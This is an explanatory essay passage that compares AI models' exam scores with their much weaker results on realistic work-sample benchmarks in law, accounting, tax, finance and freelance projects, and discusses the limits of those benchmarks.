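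The bar examination tests the ability to explain the law more thoroughly than any other skill. No bar examination tests whether a candidate knows which office in Baton Rouge helps tenants, but a tenant facing eviction may need that information more than a correct explanation of the statute.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.44% on 262 expert-written immigration law questions, the highest score of any model tested by October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology*. It also ranked second on LegalBench.

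### Accounting, tax and investment work

The best-known test of bookkeeping is AccountingBench, which the accounting software company Penrose published in 2025. Models kept a real company's books month after month. The strongest did well at first, but their mistakes accumulated. Those models are now old, and DualEntry's more recent test covers separate tasks rather than a year of connected accounts. A firm that wanted to hand over its ledger to a model would learn far more from a repeat of AccountingBench with current models than from DualEntry's test.

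Tax work is still very hard for models. Surge AI's tax test has 50 assignments, with about 36 files each. The model must review a client's records, spot issues the client may have missed, and prepare the work. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95% on the marking guide. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing on 10.8% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 9.2%, despite its near-perfect score on Japan's bar paper.

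In finance, the best score depends heavily on the test. The August 2026 Finance Agent result comes from *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a page by the software vendor AllMind. The SnorkelFinance and MBABench results appear alongside Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

| Test | Kind of work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial research and analysis | 50.9% |
| Surge AI's finance test | Corporate finance, banking, credit and investing | 42.5% |
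| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Gathering evidence, analysis and compliance | 25.1% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Building financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |

Finance Agent's results by category help explain the range. The best scores were 81.8% on general quantitative analysis and 79.1% on analysing company earnings, but only 36.4% on comparisons with earlier deals and 34.5% on financial modelling. Models do best on tasks that resemble examination questions, with a defined calculation and figures that are easy to find, and worse when they have to decide which adjustments to make and keep a large spreadsheet consistent.

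Personal investment advice shows a similar weakness. According to MIT Sloan, researchers had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini, then compared the answers with an economic model of good decisions over a lifetime. The chatbots sensibly advised people to save while working, hold diversified stock funds and reduce the share of stocks after 45. But they adjusted less well to shocks such as losing a job, and they let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. More structured requests improved the advice but did not fully solve the rebalancing problem. Many CFA candidates could explain why rebalancing matters, and these models probably could too if asked. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announces another test in which general-purpose models left out important details.

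### Paid work in many occupations

Three broader tests get more attention from the public, though they contain less law and accounting than people often assume.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), the paper on Surge AI's tests. *ShellBench* (2026) explains that experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. This is a fairer standard than perfection, because professionals make mistakes too. Artificial Analysis now runs the same tasks and turns blind comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings reflect whose work the judges prefer and don't measure how often that work would satisfy a client.

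*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI systems on projects that more than 250 experts had already completed in their jobs. Many of the projects had taken days or weeks. Programs check the results against hidden reference answers or fixed criteria. The strongest system at the time, which used GPT-5.5, completed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under a tenth of the hardest. Press reports that summer, such as The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’*, gave the overall result as below 25%.

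That figure is out of date. Snorkel AI reports that Gemini 4 Carbon completes 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in version 1.1, and that its average score with partial credit is 77.4%. Of those tasks, 19 are in business and finance. Only two are legal, and one of the two is to calculate fees from a billing register, so neither the old figure nor the new one helps much in deciding whether a model can do a lawyer's job.

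Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis, have changed even more. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the best system, Manus, produced work that 40 judges thought a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%, although Patel and colleagues found that it passed all three CFA levels. Many of the failures had nothing to do with professional knowledge. United Nations University lists corrupt files, missing parts and drawings that did not match each other. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

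The figure rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so any claim about what models cannot do at work needs a date. Examination scores could not have shown this improvement because the leading models were already scoring close to the maximum.

### What the work requires and examinations leave out

Unlike clients, examiners give candidates the facts they need, usually with few others. *WorkWorlds* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did the same eight tasks in two settings, one with a company's full set of files and the other with files an expert had picked for the task. The agents did better with the selected files in seven of the tasks, mainly because they found the relevant evidence more often. A model that can correctly interpret a dealer's signed letter can still give the wrong advice if it never opens the email with the letter attached.

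The amount of material also matters. An exam question about merchants' offers fits in a paragraph, while Surge AI's tax assignments average about 36 files. Some of the most important facts may also be ones the client never noticed.

Mistakes also last longer at work. An examination candidate who gets one question wrong can still get the next one right. The company that paid $12,000 on 1 October for a year's insurance is an example. Recording the whole amount as that year's expense would lose one mark in an examination. If a model does this in the company's accounts, it overstates the year's costs by $9,000 and understates the next year's by the same amount. The tax calculation and the forecast that the company shows its bank may then be wrong as well.

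Professional work sometimes requires stopping to ask a question, which an examination candidate cannot do. An accountant who finds an unexplained payment to a director should ask about it before deciding how to record it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. That is the right behaviour, but a developer's description is weak evidence that the model does it reliably. A firm could test this by removing one essential document from each of twenty closed files and counting how often the model reports that it is missing.

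### Problems with work-sample tests

A low score on realistic work does not by itself show that a model is worse than a professional. Harvey's leaderboard includes no human lawyers. A score of 20.8% would look respectable if experienced lawyers also missed at least one criterion in most of these tasks, but poor if they completed 80% of them. GDPval avoids this problem by comparing models with people directly, and the other tests would be much easier to interpret if they did the same.

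How well models appear to perform also depends on the pass mark. Fortune (2026) reports that in an MIT study of workplace tasks, models in late 2025 reached a minimally sufficient standard in about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50%. The 65% figure is relevant to a firm that wants a rough first draft, but a firm that plans to send the document straight to a client needs the figure for superior work.

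Models grade the legal work in Harvey's test, and a model also played the client in the legal-aid test. Artificial Analysis found that its judges had little tendency to favour their own work, but this does not show that lawyers would agree with their marks. Using programs instead, as the Berkeley team did, makes the marking consistent but limits the test to work with a checkable result, such as the total on a bill. A program can hardly tell whether a letter will persuade a landlord to settle.

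Experts disagree about what belongs in a task, and their choices affect the scores. In *WorkWorlds*, switching from one expert's selection of files to another's changed the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. Unclear instructions can also affect scores. Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's 220 public tasks as well specified. On the other 11%, a model might lose because it could not ask what the client meant, as it could in a real office.

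The samples are also small. The gap between the top two systems on Harvey's test is about seven tasks out of 120, and each area of practice has only five tasks. Five pension tasks are too few for a pensions firm to choose a system by, and the overall average is an even worse guide because it mostly reflects other kinds of law.

Companies that sell legal AI, training data or financial software built or published most of these tests. Some benefit if the tasks look hard, because developers then need more data. Others benefit if their own products look good. These incentives don't mean the scores are wrong, but the makers of work-sample tests could adopt some of the bar examiners' methods, such as surveying practitioners to decide which tasks to include, trying the tasks on people first, and publishing how often the judges agree.
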